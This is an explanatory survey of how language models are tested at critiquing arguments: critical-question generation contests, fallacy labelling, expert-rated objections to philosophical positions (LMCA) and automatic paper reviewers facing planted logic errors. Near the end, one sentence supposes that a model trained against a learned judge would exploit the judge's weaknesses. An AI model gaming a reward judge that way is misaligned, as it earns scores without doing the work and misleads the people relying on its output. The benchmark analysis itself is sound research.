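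The method fails most clearly on a good question that nobody has asked before. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition on the same test passages. Thirteen teams submitted questions, and the organisers read any question from a team's best entry that the program couldn't match. The program had rated 51 of the 102 questions from the eventual winner, ELLIS Alicante, as useful. About 29 others matched no reference, and the organisers judged 18 of those useful, which raised the team's score from 50.0% to 67.6%. COGNAC, which had led the automatic ranking, gained only one question and finished second with 62.7%. The two teams finished five questions apart out of 102, a gap that could easily be chance.

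The organisers' judgements have since become extra references, bringing the average to about 69 per passage. With this longer list, the scoring methods missed only about 5% of the useful questions from two baseline models. However, the new references come from systems built in 2025. A much better model might generate questions that none of those systems produced, and the scoring methods would again give it no credit for them.

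### What goes wrong in the bad questions

The 2024 pilot study counted how many questions had each type of fault. Llama 2 and Zephyr, two open models that are now very old, wrote 495 questions about 21 passages. Of these, 66 were generic, such as "What assumptions is the argument making?" Another 50 introduced concepts absent from the passage, and 46 criticised views the speaker didn't hold. The remaining 25 faulty outputs had other problems, and often weren't questions at all.

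That left 308 relevant questions, but many only asked for more information. Annotators checked 242 pairings of a question with an argument and found that in 87 of them, the answer couldn't make the argument less acceptable. Of the original 495 questions, 28% counted as valid. This is probably an underestimate, because Calvo Figueras and Agerri couldn't validate 117 relevant questions that didn't correspond to any argument marked in the dataset.

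Some of these problems got worse when the prompt defined a critical question. The share of generic questions from Zephyr rose from zero to 33%, although both models were about half as likely to criticise views the speaker didn't hold.

The models' valid questions also differed from Walton's. About 16% were requests for a definition, a type absent from the template questions. Only 3% were about exceptions, compared with 18% of the template questions. Defeasible arguments often fail because of exceptions, which a user who relies only on a model's questions may miss.

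Stronger models made similar mistakes in the 2025 competition. In one short passage, Hillary Clinton says she opposed an agreement once its terms were settled, but she doesn't name the agreement, and many systems made up the missing detail. In another, the debate moderator Lester Holt accuses Donald Trump of having told a falsehood for years. Many systems wrote questions that challenged Trump and so supported the argument they were supposed to test. One team, Nompt, avoided this error on Holt's passages by removing the speakers' names and extracting the main points before writing any questions, but it finished last overall.

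### Writing questions and choosing among them

Many teams tried to filter out bad questions by having one model write extra questions and another select the best. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) describe the winning version in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*. The first model writes eight questions, four with the passage's argumentation schemes in the prompt and four without. The second picks three, with instructions to treat repetition among the eight as a sign that a question is important.

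The winning entry used GPT-4o for both jobs, although the team developed the system with two small open models that can run on a student's laptop, and the paper presents it that way. The team's three entries had the following automatic scores.

| Writer | Selector | Useful questions | Questions with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | 36.3% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 44.1% | 36% |
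| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 28% |

The organisers hand-checked only the GPT-4o entry, so its final 67.6% isn't comparable with the two small models' 36.3%. When they later rescored every entry automatically with the longer reference list, the small models got between 48% and 62%, depending on which of three matching methods was used. The GPT-4o entry got about 67% with all three, partly because its own questions had been added to the references.

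The team's development tests suggest that selecting useful questions is harder than generating them. When three of Llama's eight questions were chosen at random, 55.9% were useful, compared with 59.3% when Gemma chose. A perfect selector using the reference labels would have reached 93.5%. On average, four or five of the eight questions were useful, so three good ones were nearly always available, but Gemma usually failed to pick them.

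Larger models had the same difficulty. Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller models criteria based on the annotators' guidelines and asked them to label questions without references. None reached a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels, which is barely better than chance. Prometheus 2, a model trained to evaluate other models' output, rated questions far too highly. It labeled 25% of the questions useful when annotators had labeled them invalid, and another 23.5% useful when annotators had labeled them unhelpful.

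Some of Prometheus's errors repeated a misreading in the question it was evaluating. Trump had said that the best person in Clinton's campaign was the mainstream media, meaning that the media were on Clinton's side. A model interpreted "the best person" as a member of the campaign staff and generated a question about how the media had influenced this person. Prometheus labeled the question useful.

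In another case, Prometheus rejected a good question because the text didn't explicitly state the claim it challenged. Hillary Clinton had mentioned Bill Clinton's policies and the economic growth of the 1990s together, and the question asked about the causal link between them. The annotators thought she was implying this link, since otherwise she would have had no reason to mention both. A judge that accepts only questions about explicit claims will reject many of the questions that matter most, because speakers often leave their weakest causal claims implicit.

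Argumentation schemes gave mixed results. Three of the four best teams used them, but other teams saw no gain, and some found that schemes made the questions rigid. In the winning team's tests with small models, 62.4% of questions were useful when the team combined those written with and without schemes, compared with 57.7% without schemes and 56.5% with schemes alone. Human annotators had identified these schemes. An ordinary user's text has no such annotation, so a model would have to identify the schemes itself. Ajjour and colleagues found in ArgBench that Mistral-22b never scored above 0.27 out of 1 when sorting arguments into seven scheme categories.

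### Naming a fallacy from a list

Fallacy classification is a closed task, in which the model picks a label such as "false dilemma" or "appeal to emotion" from a list. Answers are much easier to mark because they either match the correct label or don't. Ajjour and colleagues report detailed results on fallacies and related tasks for three open models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B. They calculate F1 for each label and average the results, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

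| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two premises connects a reason to a claim | 0.908 |
| Decide whether a post attacks the person instead of the argument | 0.873 |
| Name the fallacy in a short argument, from 13 options | 0.514 |
| Find and name the fallacies in an election debate | 0.126 |

The last score is so low partly because a model gets credit only if it marks exactly the same text as the annotators. A model that found every fallacy but included one extra word each time would score zero. Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to logic. When Qwen3-32b was told to think step by step, it reached its word limit before answering on 78% of the items in this group of tasks, and the researchers assigned random labels to those items. It scored 0.214 on the 13 fallacies, compared with 0.402 when it answered directly.

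Prompting the model to examine the argument first can help considerably. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, had a model write a counterargument, an explanation and a statement of the text's goal, then turn each into a question about the text. When GPT-4's prompt included these questions, ranked by the model's confidence, its accuracy on five datasets rose from 18–60% to 40–86%. The 86% is from a dataset of only 154 examples, and the test set probably included fewer than half of them. On LOGIC, the dataset behind ArgBench's 13-fallacy task, accuracy rose only from 40% to 49%. Every example in LOGIC contains a fallacy, so these results can't show how often a model would find a fallacy in a sound argument.

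Breaking the task into smaller steps can help too. *Follow My Lead* (2025) describes a method that turns the description of each fallacy into a series of yes-or-no decisions. The method substantially improved results on several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.

A wrong label doesn't always mean the model missed the gap. One item in LOGIC argues that there must be objective rights and wrongs, because otherwise torturing babies for fun could be right. The answer key labels this an appeal to emotion. Llama 3.3 70B called it a false dilemma and explained that someone can reject objective morality without accepting torture, since there are other moral frameworks. The model got no credit for naming a real gap in the argument.

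A correct label also doesn't show that the model understood the gap, because the model could have picked the label from a surface cue, such as the word "all". Even if the model did understand, the label leaves out much of what a critic needs to say. One argument in LOGIC is that a meteorologist is unreliable because one forecast, for May's rainfall, was wrong. Jeong and colleagues give the example "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks." The label for both is "faulty generalisation", but they fail for different reasons. The meteorologist argument starts from a fact and concludes too much from it, so a critic should ask how the other forecasts turned out. The Annie argument is valid once we add that Annie is a girl, but its premise that all girls like Starbucks is false. Qwen3-32b did explain in its working that one wrong forecast isn't enough to call the meteorologist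 unreliable, but it would have got the same mark for guessing the label.

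## Rating objections to philosophical arguments

The fallacy tests have an answer key, but nobody can write one for a question such as whether humans have free will. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), for questions like this. Each item consists of a position, an objection to it and at least one expert's ratings of the objection. Models rate the same objections, and the test measures how closely their ratings match the experts'.

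### Why the experts don't rate conclusions

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody has the right answer or an agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Questions in ethics and about the nature of consciousness usually qualify. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because experiments can settle it. LMCA is based on the idea that experts can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion.

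In the paper's example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that our intuitions about some cases, such as killing one person to save five, depend on more than the consequences. He could also object that utilitarianism has problems when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that the objection from intuitions is more central and the objection from infinity is harder to rebut. They can also agree that the objection from infinity is almost irrelevant if Alice has limited the theory to finite cases. For this reason, experts rate each objection alongside the exact text it attacks.

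Some evidence supports this idea. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but people on both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments. Cooper and colleagues also mention an objection whose strength the raters largely agreed on, even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. However, some objections simply deny a contested claim, such as that God exists, and an expert can't rate their strength without taking a side.

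### The seven ratings

Each rating is a number from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the objection is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes some effort can tell what the objection means |
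| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the objection |
| Single issue | Whether the objection sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the objection is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength matter most, and the rubric defines both by how much a reader's confidence should fall. Suppose someone argues that a festival has a 75% chance of being cancelled, because rain and a strike each have an independent 50% chance and either would cancel it. If the strike were impossible, the chance of cancellation would fall by a third, from 75% to 50%, so an objection to the strike claim has a centrality of 1/3. If the objection shows only that the strike is half as likely as claimed, its strength is 0.5. The product, 1/6, is the share of the position that the objection refutes. A direct calculation gives the same result, since a 25% chance of a strike makes the chance of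 cancellation 62.5%, which is one sixth less than 75%.

Cooper and colleagues use only the product of centrality and strength when they score models, because raters often can't say how to divide the credit between the two. Suppose someone defends approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. A critic replies that approval voting is bad because it fails a vital criterion. Approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion hardly matters. One rater might say that the critic attacks the whole position (centrality 1) but barely weakens it (strength 0.1). Another might say that the critic completely refutes (strength 1) a minor claim about the criterion (centrality 0.1). The raters disagree about both numbers, but both products are 0.1.

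The rubric sets a high standard for pointing out a gap. An objection that a premise "may not be true" gets the same centrality score as one that calls the premise false. But it scores low on strength unless the critic gives a reason to doubt the premise or the premise is obviously suspect. For example, a critic might tell the councillor who wants to remove the cycle lane, "You haven't shown that 200 riders a day is too few." This objection is central, but it tells the councillor nothing new. It would be much stronger if the critic added that most of the riders are children who would otherwise cycle among lorries. By this standard, most of the critical questions in the previous tests would score close to zero, including many that annotators labelled useful.

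Raters also have to consider whether anyone who held the position would already know the point being raised. For example, an objection that a policy might have downsides should score zero for strength if it doesn't name one. When a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading against which the objection is weakest. An objection that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings should get a very low score, even though the author might find it helpful to learn that the text allows both.

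### The Aunt Dahlia example

Many philosophers hold that no argument can get from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. This is known as the is/ought gap. One position in LMCA tries to bridge it with an argument about characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
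3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

According to the position, both premises are factual, since one is that someone holds a belief and the other is that certain beliefs are true. The argument is also valid, so if the is/ought gap is real, something must be wrong with the premises.

One weak objection in the dataset is that the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought". The word appears there only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia thinks. She could be mistaken, so premise 1 could be true even if Bertie had no duty to marry anyone. A much better objection starts with almost the same words but locates the "ought" in premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, that person ought to do it. According to this objection, premise 2 is therefore a moral claim, although it looks like a fact about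 her beliefs.

Three experts rated both objections. The table compares their ratings with the ratings Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the weak objection.

| Rating | Weak objection: experts | Weak objection: Claude Opus 4 | Strong objection: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
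| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset. In its reasoning, the model correctly wrote that premise 1 describes a belief, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider this a typical failure, in which a model gives a verdict after little reasoning. They found that models reasoned more thoroughly when the prompt included examples, which prevented some but not all of these failures.

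The experts' ratings are also open to question. A philosopher could answer the strong objection by saying that premise 2 doesn't by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything, since Aunt Dahlia might have no moral beliefs. That reply may fail, but it makes a perfect score for strength seem generous. The two zeros for correctness are also too low, because the weak objection accurately says that the argument is valid, but neither point justifies Opus 4's rating of 0.9.

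### The pairwise ranking loss

Cooper and colleagues needed a way to turn thousands of such ratings into one score per model. Their main measure in 2025 was the weighted pairwise ranking error, which depends on how a model orders objections to the same position. For each pair of objections, the loss is zero if the model prefers the one the expert rated higher. If the model prefers the other one, the loss is the difference between the expert's two ratings. A tie costs half the difference. With $r_i > r_j$ for the expert's overall ratings of a pair and $n$ for the number of pairs, the loss for one position is

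$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,(r_i - r_j),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 0 for the right order, 1 for the wrong order and ½ for a tie. The final score is the average over positions, and lower is better.

Suppose an expert rates objections A, B and C at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The differences are 0.5 between A and B, 0.6 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and C.

| Model's order, best first | Pairs in the wrong order | Loss |
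|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | None | 0 |
| A, C, B | B and C | 0.1/3 ≈ 0.033 |
| B, A, C | A and B | 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167 |
| C, B, A | All three | 1.2/3 = 0.4 |

The penalty for swapping A and B is five times the penalty for swapping B and C, although each is a single mistake. This makes sense because an expert who rates two objections at 0.4 and 0.3 might easily reverse them on another day, but would have to change their mind much more to reverse 0.9 and 0.4.

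The loss depends only on the order of the model's ratings, not on how high they are. A model that rated A, B and C at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would have a loss of zero, but a user who asked it about C would get a nearly perfect rating for a poor objection. Cooper and colleagues ignored the level because objections in LMCA average a little over 0.3, and they didn't want to reward models for guessing the average. On mean squared error, a common measure that does depend on the level, only a few of the leading models beat a program that gave every objection the dataset's average rating.

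### Results from 2025

The first results, from September 2025, cover 856 pairs of objections to 255 positions. They are now mainly of historical interest.

| Judge | Ranking loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

The 95% confidence intervals are mostly around ±0.02, so GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1 may be due to chance. Random ratings should lose half of the average difference between paired objections, which puts that average at about 0.35. GPT-5 lost about 23% of it, so with each pair weighted by the gap between its ratings, GPT-5 put that share of pairs in the wrong order, compared with half for guessing.

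Extended thinking, a setting that lets a model write long private reasoning before it answers, made little difference. It reduced Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 and increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suggest that companies train this kind of thinking mostly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy. However, they prompted every model to think step by step, so the comparison was between shorter and longer reasoning. A model that had to answer at once might have done worse.

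A later comparison supports this. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes experiments with LMCA, reports a ranking loss of 0.0651 for Claude Opus 4.8 when it returned only a number and 0.0501 when it reasoned first. Both are lower than GPT-5's 0.080, but the model may account for only part of the improvement because the evaluation was small and used several answers per objection.

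### The 2026 version and the index built on it

LMCA has since grown by about half, and its headline score has changed.

| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Objections | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Main score | Ranking loss (lower is better) | Correlation × 100 (higher is better) |

The number of ratings in the old version is almost the same as the number of objections in the new one, so confusing the two would make it look as if the dataset hadn't grown.

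Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines the current score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The maximum is 100, but the LMCA team estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy.

Like the ranking loss, correlation doesn't measure whether a model's ratings are close to the experts' ratings. If experts rated three objections 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 and a model rated them 0.97, 0.82 and 0.79, the correlation would be perfect. A high LMCA score therefore shows that a model can tell better objections from worse ones, but not that an objection it rates at 0.8 is any good.

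*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench is a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about agents that face accurate predictions of their own behaviour or deal with near copies of themselves.

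On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, at 73.6 ± 2.1. The index combines LMCA, weighted at 0.6, with ACCoRD and DTBench, weighted at 0.2 each, so it gives only a rough idea of how well Opus 5 judges objections. Its ceiling is 91, which a model would reach with 85 on LMCA and 100 on each of the other tests. To reach 73.6, Opus 5 would need 56 on LMCA if it had perfect scores on the other two tests, and more if it didn't. DTBench no longer separates the best models well, since Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of its questions correctly.

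The best models still scored well below the ceiling on LMCA itself. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA scores would start to level off near the ceiling around August 2027.

### How much depends on one rater

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections in the 2025 version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version. Many objections have no other rating, so the models' scores largely measure agreement with one philosophically trained person. To test how much this matters, the researchers had four people independently rate the same 52 objections, and two more people rated some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed.

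In this exercise, Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings, with half the weight on the overall rating. They didn't use the ranking loss. Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. After Cooper rechecked most of them, before seeing anyone else's, the difference fell to 0.077. GPT-5's ratings differed from the average by 0.169. A single expert's first ratings thus contain a good deal of noise, some of which disappears when the expert looks again. The humans' advantage over GPT-5 is partly due to the average including their ratings but not the model's.

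Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households and compensating them. The objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four experts gave the objection overall ratings of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about whether anyone who proposed forced relocation would already have taken that right into account.

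Another remaining disagreement was about an intuition. The position was that a lack of money never makes people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The objection was that if one person is born without legs and the government removes another's legs at birth, it would be odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Cooper rated the objection 0.35 overall, while three colleagues rated it between 0.70 and 0.78. A model that agreed with the colleagues would score worse when graded against Cooper's ratings, even though the example doesn't show that Cooper was right.

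Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest model judges. This probably corrected some real mistakes, but it may also have made the models look slightly better, because it would catch only mistakes that the models didn't share.

### Style cues and a trained judge

Language models wrote about half of the objections in the 2025 version, and these were weak more often than the others. Long objections by the researchers were almost always strong, and they have a recognisable style. Cooper and colleagues therefore suspected that a model could do well by recognising who had written an objection, without following the argument. For most of the project, the raters couldn't see who had written an objection, but they could often tell when it was a model.

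*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides the most direct evidence on this problem. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, and asked it to rate each objection with a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol before writing one, so the researchers averaged the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the rating was 7.4. This takes one step, whereas written reasoning can take thousands and can lead to a different rating each time.

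They then trained the model on the experts' ratings. If they had trained only on the model's average rating, it could have produced a 4.5 by splitting its probability equally between 0 and 9. So they rewarded the model for spreading its probability in a bell curve around the expert's rating. This penalized nearby digits only slightly, which also suits uncertain ratings. In all five divisions of the data into training and test objections, the trained model ranked objections better than the original. It closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8.

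Most of the improvement was in rating bad objections. In one test set, experts had given 100 objections an overall rating of 0.1 or less. The original model rated 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high. These figures are more informative than the ranking loss for someone who relies on a model to screen objections, because they show how often the original model mistook a nearly worthless objection for an excellent one.

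The difference between 29% and 10% looks like a preference for the way models write, but the selection of objections could also explain it. The LMCA team deliberately added model-written objections that divided the best model judges, and others that those judges rated highly. Any similar model would probably overrate objections chosen this way, whatever their style.

The trained judge might also have learned a shortcut, such as giving low ratings to anything that sounds like a chatbot. To test this, the researchers reworded the objections and translated them into Mandarin. The improvement persisted on the reworded versions, but on the Mandarin versions the trained judge did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions. Longer training seems to fix much of this, judging by the ranking losses for one division.

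| Training | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 passes through the data | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 passes through the data | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The judge trained for 12 passes was trained on only 262 rated objections, so a few hundred expert ratings can apparently improve a model's judgement considerably. The results make it unlikely that the judge just memorised particular phrases, but it may still have relied on cues that survive rewording and translation, such as an objection's length or how general its points are. A stronger test would compare the judge's rankings separately within the model-written objections and within the human-written ones, because the judge could not then rely on who wrote each objection.

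### Judging an objection and writing one

People who ask a model to critique their argument usually want it to produce the objections. LMCA instead has the model rate objections it is given, and the index counts only this skill. A model might recognise the right objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument but not look for an "ought" in premise 2 unprompted. Conversely, in the tests of critical questions, small models usually wrote enough useful questions but did little better than chance at picking them out.

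The dataset can also help test how well models write objections. If a position already has three rated objections, one model can write a fourth, and another can rate it after reading the rubric and the three rated examples. Cooper and colleagues say that this produces fairly accurate ratings, and they hope to add a measure of writing to the index. A rating of 0.6 for a new objection wouldn't show whether the model had missed one worth 0.9. To estimate a detection rate, someone would need a list of the serious objections to each position, and for most philosophical positions nobody can be sure that such a list is complete.

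The researchers selected many of the model-written objections in LMCA to be hard to judge, so the weak ones are not a fair sample of what models write. The raters noticed that models sometimes made a correct point, apparently by accident, but the rest of the objection showed a lack of understanding. The raters disagreed about how much credit such an objection deserved. An author who reads only its first sentence might give it too much credit.

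In principle, a good judge could help train a model to write better objections, by scoring the model's objections and rewarding the best. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes this as a next step but expects that models would find ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If the original Qwen model had been the judge, a model could have earned high scores with objections that experts consider almost worthless.

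## Research papers whose conclusions no longer follow from their results

Even experts disagree about how far a philosophical objection succeeds. Testers can avoid much of this problem with research papers by taking a paper whose reasoning holds, breaking one inference and checking whether a reviewer reacts. Dycke and Gurevych did this with 12 automatic reviewers, which are programs that read a paper and write a report like a human referee's.

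### Results, conclusions and findings

Dycke and Gurevych arrange a paper's results, conclusions and findings in a hierarchy, with the paper's method at the base. The method produces the results, which are typically numbers in a table. The findings are the paper's contributions to its field.

Suppose a paper compares a new translation program with an old one. The new program makes 12 errors per page on news articles and 20 on novels, while the old one makes 15 and 26. The authors draw two conclusions, that the new program is more accurate on news and that it is more accurate on novels. Their finding is that it translates both kinds of text better. If their finding were instead that it translates every kind of text better, the two conclusions would no longer support that finding. Dycke and Gurevych call this overclaiming and describe it as a common fault.

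In their notation, $R(c)$ is the set of results behind a conclusion $c$, and $C(f)$ is the set of conclusions behind a finding $f$. Then

$$c \text{ is sound} \iff \text{every result in } R(c) \text{ is sound and } R(c) \text{ jointly supports } c,$$

$$f \text{ is sound} \iff \text{every conclusion in } C(f) \text{ is sound and } C(f) \text{ jointly supports } f.$$

Both sets contain only what the claim needs, so one bad result brings down every conclusion and finding that depends on it.

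Dycke and Gurevych damaged only the steps from results to conclusions and from conclusions to findings, because checking these mostly requires only the paper itself. Judging a method also takes outside knowledge, such as which experimental practices a field accepts. With the damage limited to those steps, ignorance of other research would be unlikely to explain why a reviewer missed the flaw.

### Three ways to break a paper

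OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extracted each paper's results, conclusions and findings. It then damaged the logic behind the most important finding and edited the passages, tables or captions that stated the altered claim. A model judge rejected edits that were implausible or left the logic intact. Each paper had up to three damaged versions, one for each level.

| Level | What the edit does | Example from the dataset |
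|---|---|---|
| Finding | Claims more than the conclusions support | A speech model that beat text-only systems and earlier speech models now beats all existing models |
| Conclusion | Adds a result that the experiments never produced | A 5% gain in accuracy on a mathematics test gains a companion, "an even greater improvement of 7%" |
| Result | Weakens or reverses a result but leaves the conclusion alone | ChatGPT's consistency score drops from 0.907 to 0.807 |

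How GPT-4o-mini edits a finding depends on the type of claim. It changes a correlation into a causal claim, reverses the direction of a causal claim ("A causes B" becomes "B causes A"), and deletes the conditions from a claim that holds only under certain conditions.

Changing a paper's correlational claim to a causal one doesn't always introduce a flaw. Suppose a paper reports that longer prompts go with more mistakes. If the researchers collected prompts that users had written, the longer ones may also have contained harder questions, which would make difficulty a confounder. But if the researchers lengthened the prompts themselves and kept everything else the same, the results would support a causal claim. AI researchers often run the second kind of experiment.

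### Why harmless edits are the right control

The dataset contains 133 papers accepted at AI and language-technology conferences between 2023 and 2025, and 391 damaged versions of them. An automatic reviewer may write a noticeably different review after any change to the text, even a change in spelling, so a difference between the reviews of a damaged version and its original does not necessarily show that the reviewer noticed the damage.

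Dycke and Gurevych therefore made another 540 versions with harmless edits. The edits switched sentences between active and passive voice or spelling between American and British, added small language mistakes, or moved tables and captions to the end. The researchers then compared the reviews of the original and harmless versions and calculated the share of all distinct points that appeared in both. The most consistent reviewer scored 0.57 and the least consistent 0.27. If each review makes ten points, these scores correspond to about seven and four shared points.

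A few new criticisms in the review of a damaged paper are therefore weak evidence that the reviewer detected the damage. The harmless versions show how much reviews change when the logic stays the same, and a reviewer that follows the logic should react more to the damaged versions. The harmless edits changed about 770 characters per version, compared with 580 for the damaging ones, so a stronger reaction to the damaged papers would be hard to explain by the amount of changed text.

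The researchers compared reviews on three measures: the number of comments about soundness, the share of statements that were positive, and the overall score.

If the measures showed no reaction from any reviewer, they might be too crude to detect one, so Dycke and Gurevych tested them on a simulated ideal reviewer. This reviewer paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper. For damaged versions, it also added a comment about the planted error and lowered the score by a random amount. All three measures clearly separated its reviews of damaged papers from its reviews of harmless versions.

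### The reviewers' reactions

Nine of the 12 automatic reviewers were general models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, prompted to write a review. Some of the prompts included the conference's guidelines. The other three were TreeReviewer, which breaks reviewing into a tree of questions, and two models trained to write reviews, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer.

None of the 12 reacted significantly more to damaged logic than to harmless edits on any of the three measures. Before the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, two of the 36 differences were significant at the usual 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

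The researchers also ranked the reviewers with a standardised measure. For each type of reaction, they took the difference between the average effect of damaging edits, $E_{\text{damaged}}$, and that of harmless edits, $E_{\text{harmless}}$, and divided it by the standard deviation of the harmless effects:

$$z = \frac{|E_{\text{damaged}} - E_{\text{harmless}}|}{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

They then averaged the three values.

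| Reviewer | Average $z$ |
|---|---|
| Simulated ideal reviewer | 1.702 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4.1, generic prompt | 0.078 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic prompt | 0.063 |
| DeepReviewer | 0.042 |
| TreeReviewer | 0.040 |
| DeepSeek-V3, generic prompt | 0.018 |

The ranking of the real reviewers means very little. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so random variation always raises $z$ above zero, and a reviewer that became more positive about damaged papers would also score above zero. With 391 damaged and 540 harmless versions, a reviewer that ignored the logic would score about 0.05 on average, assuming that its reviews vary independently. The median score of the 12 real reviewers was 0.052. Reviewer2 ranked first, but it runs on a small version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and is unlikely to follow a paper's logic better than GPT-4.1.

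The simulated reviewer's lead is also larger than a real reviewer could easily achieve. Its reviews of the original and harmless versions shared nearly all their points, with an overlap of 0.96, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4o-mini's own reviews under the same prompt. The score is calculated by dividing by a standard deviation, which is smaller for a more consistent reviewer, so GPT-4o-mini could report every planted error and still score well below 1.702.

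### Were the damaged papers really damaged?

Three postgraduate researchers in language technology checked 92 examples from 10 papers. They judged that 90.2% of the edits compromised the paper's soundness and 91.3% were plausible. They considered 79.4% minimal, while the rest also changed something other than the logic.

The annotators often disagreed about whether an edit did any damage, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.20. If they were choosing between yes and no, two of them gave the same answer about 60% of the time. They disagreed most often about edits to conclusions and findings, such as inserting the word "significant", which some readers take as a claim about statistics and others as a synonym for "large". The 90.2% therefore includes majority votes on cases where a competent reader saw no damage.

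A hand check of planted errors in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found a similar weakness. Most of the doubtful cases were changes to numbers or empirical claims, as are most of Dycke and Gurevych's edits.

The simulated reviewer's responses can't show whether the edits were real errors, because the researchers told it what each edit was supposed to have broken. The researchers also didn't ask human referees to review the damaged papers. Still, doubtful edits alone are unlikely to explain the result. If a tenth of the damaged papers were actually sound, the average reaction of a reviewer that caught every real error would be only about a tenth smaller.

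Human referees also miss this kind of flaw. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of automated research, describes a trial in which 203 referees read a paper with ten planted major errors. They found about a third of the errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

### What an average reaction can hide

Dycke and Gurevych conclude that automatic reviewers clearly lack the ability to check research logic. But their data show only that errors planted in the papers' logic had no detectable average effect on the reviews. A reviewer could mention a fair number of these errors without producing such an effect.

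Suppose the number of soundness comments varies between versions with a standard deviation of two, and a reviewer adds one comment about the planted error for 20% of the damaged papers. The average number of comments then rises by 0.2. In a test of this size, the rise would have to be roughly 0.26 to be statistically significant, even before any correction for multiple comparisons. The test would probably show no significant effect, even though the reviewer gave a useful warning about 20% of the damaged papers.

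The overall score may be an even less sensitive measure. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two open models reviewed 165 conference submissions. Their average scores for different groups of papers, including rejected ones, ranged only from 7.0 to 8.1, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. A reviewer that gives almost every paper about the same score has little room to mark one down for a broken inference.

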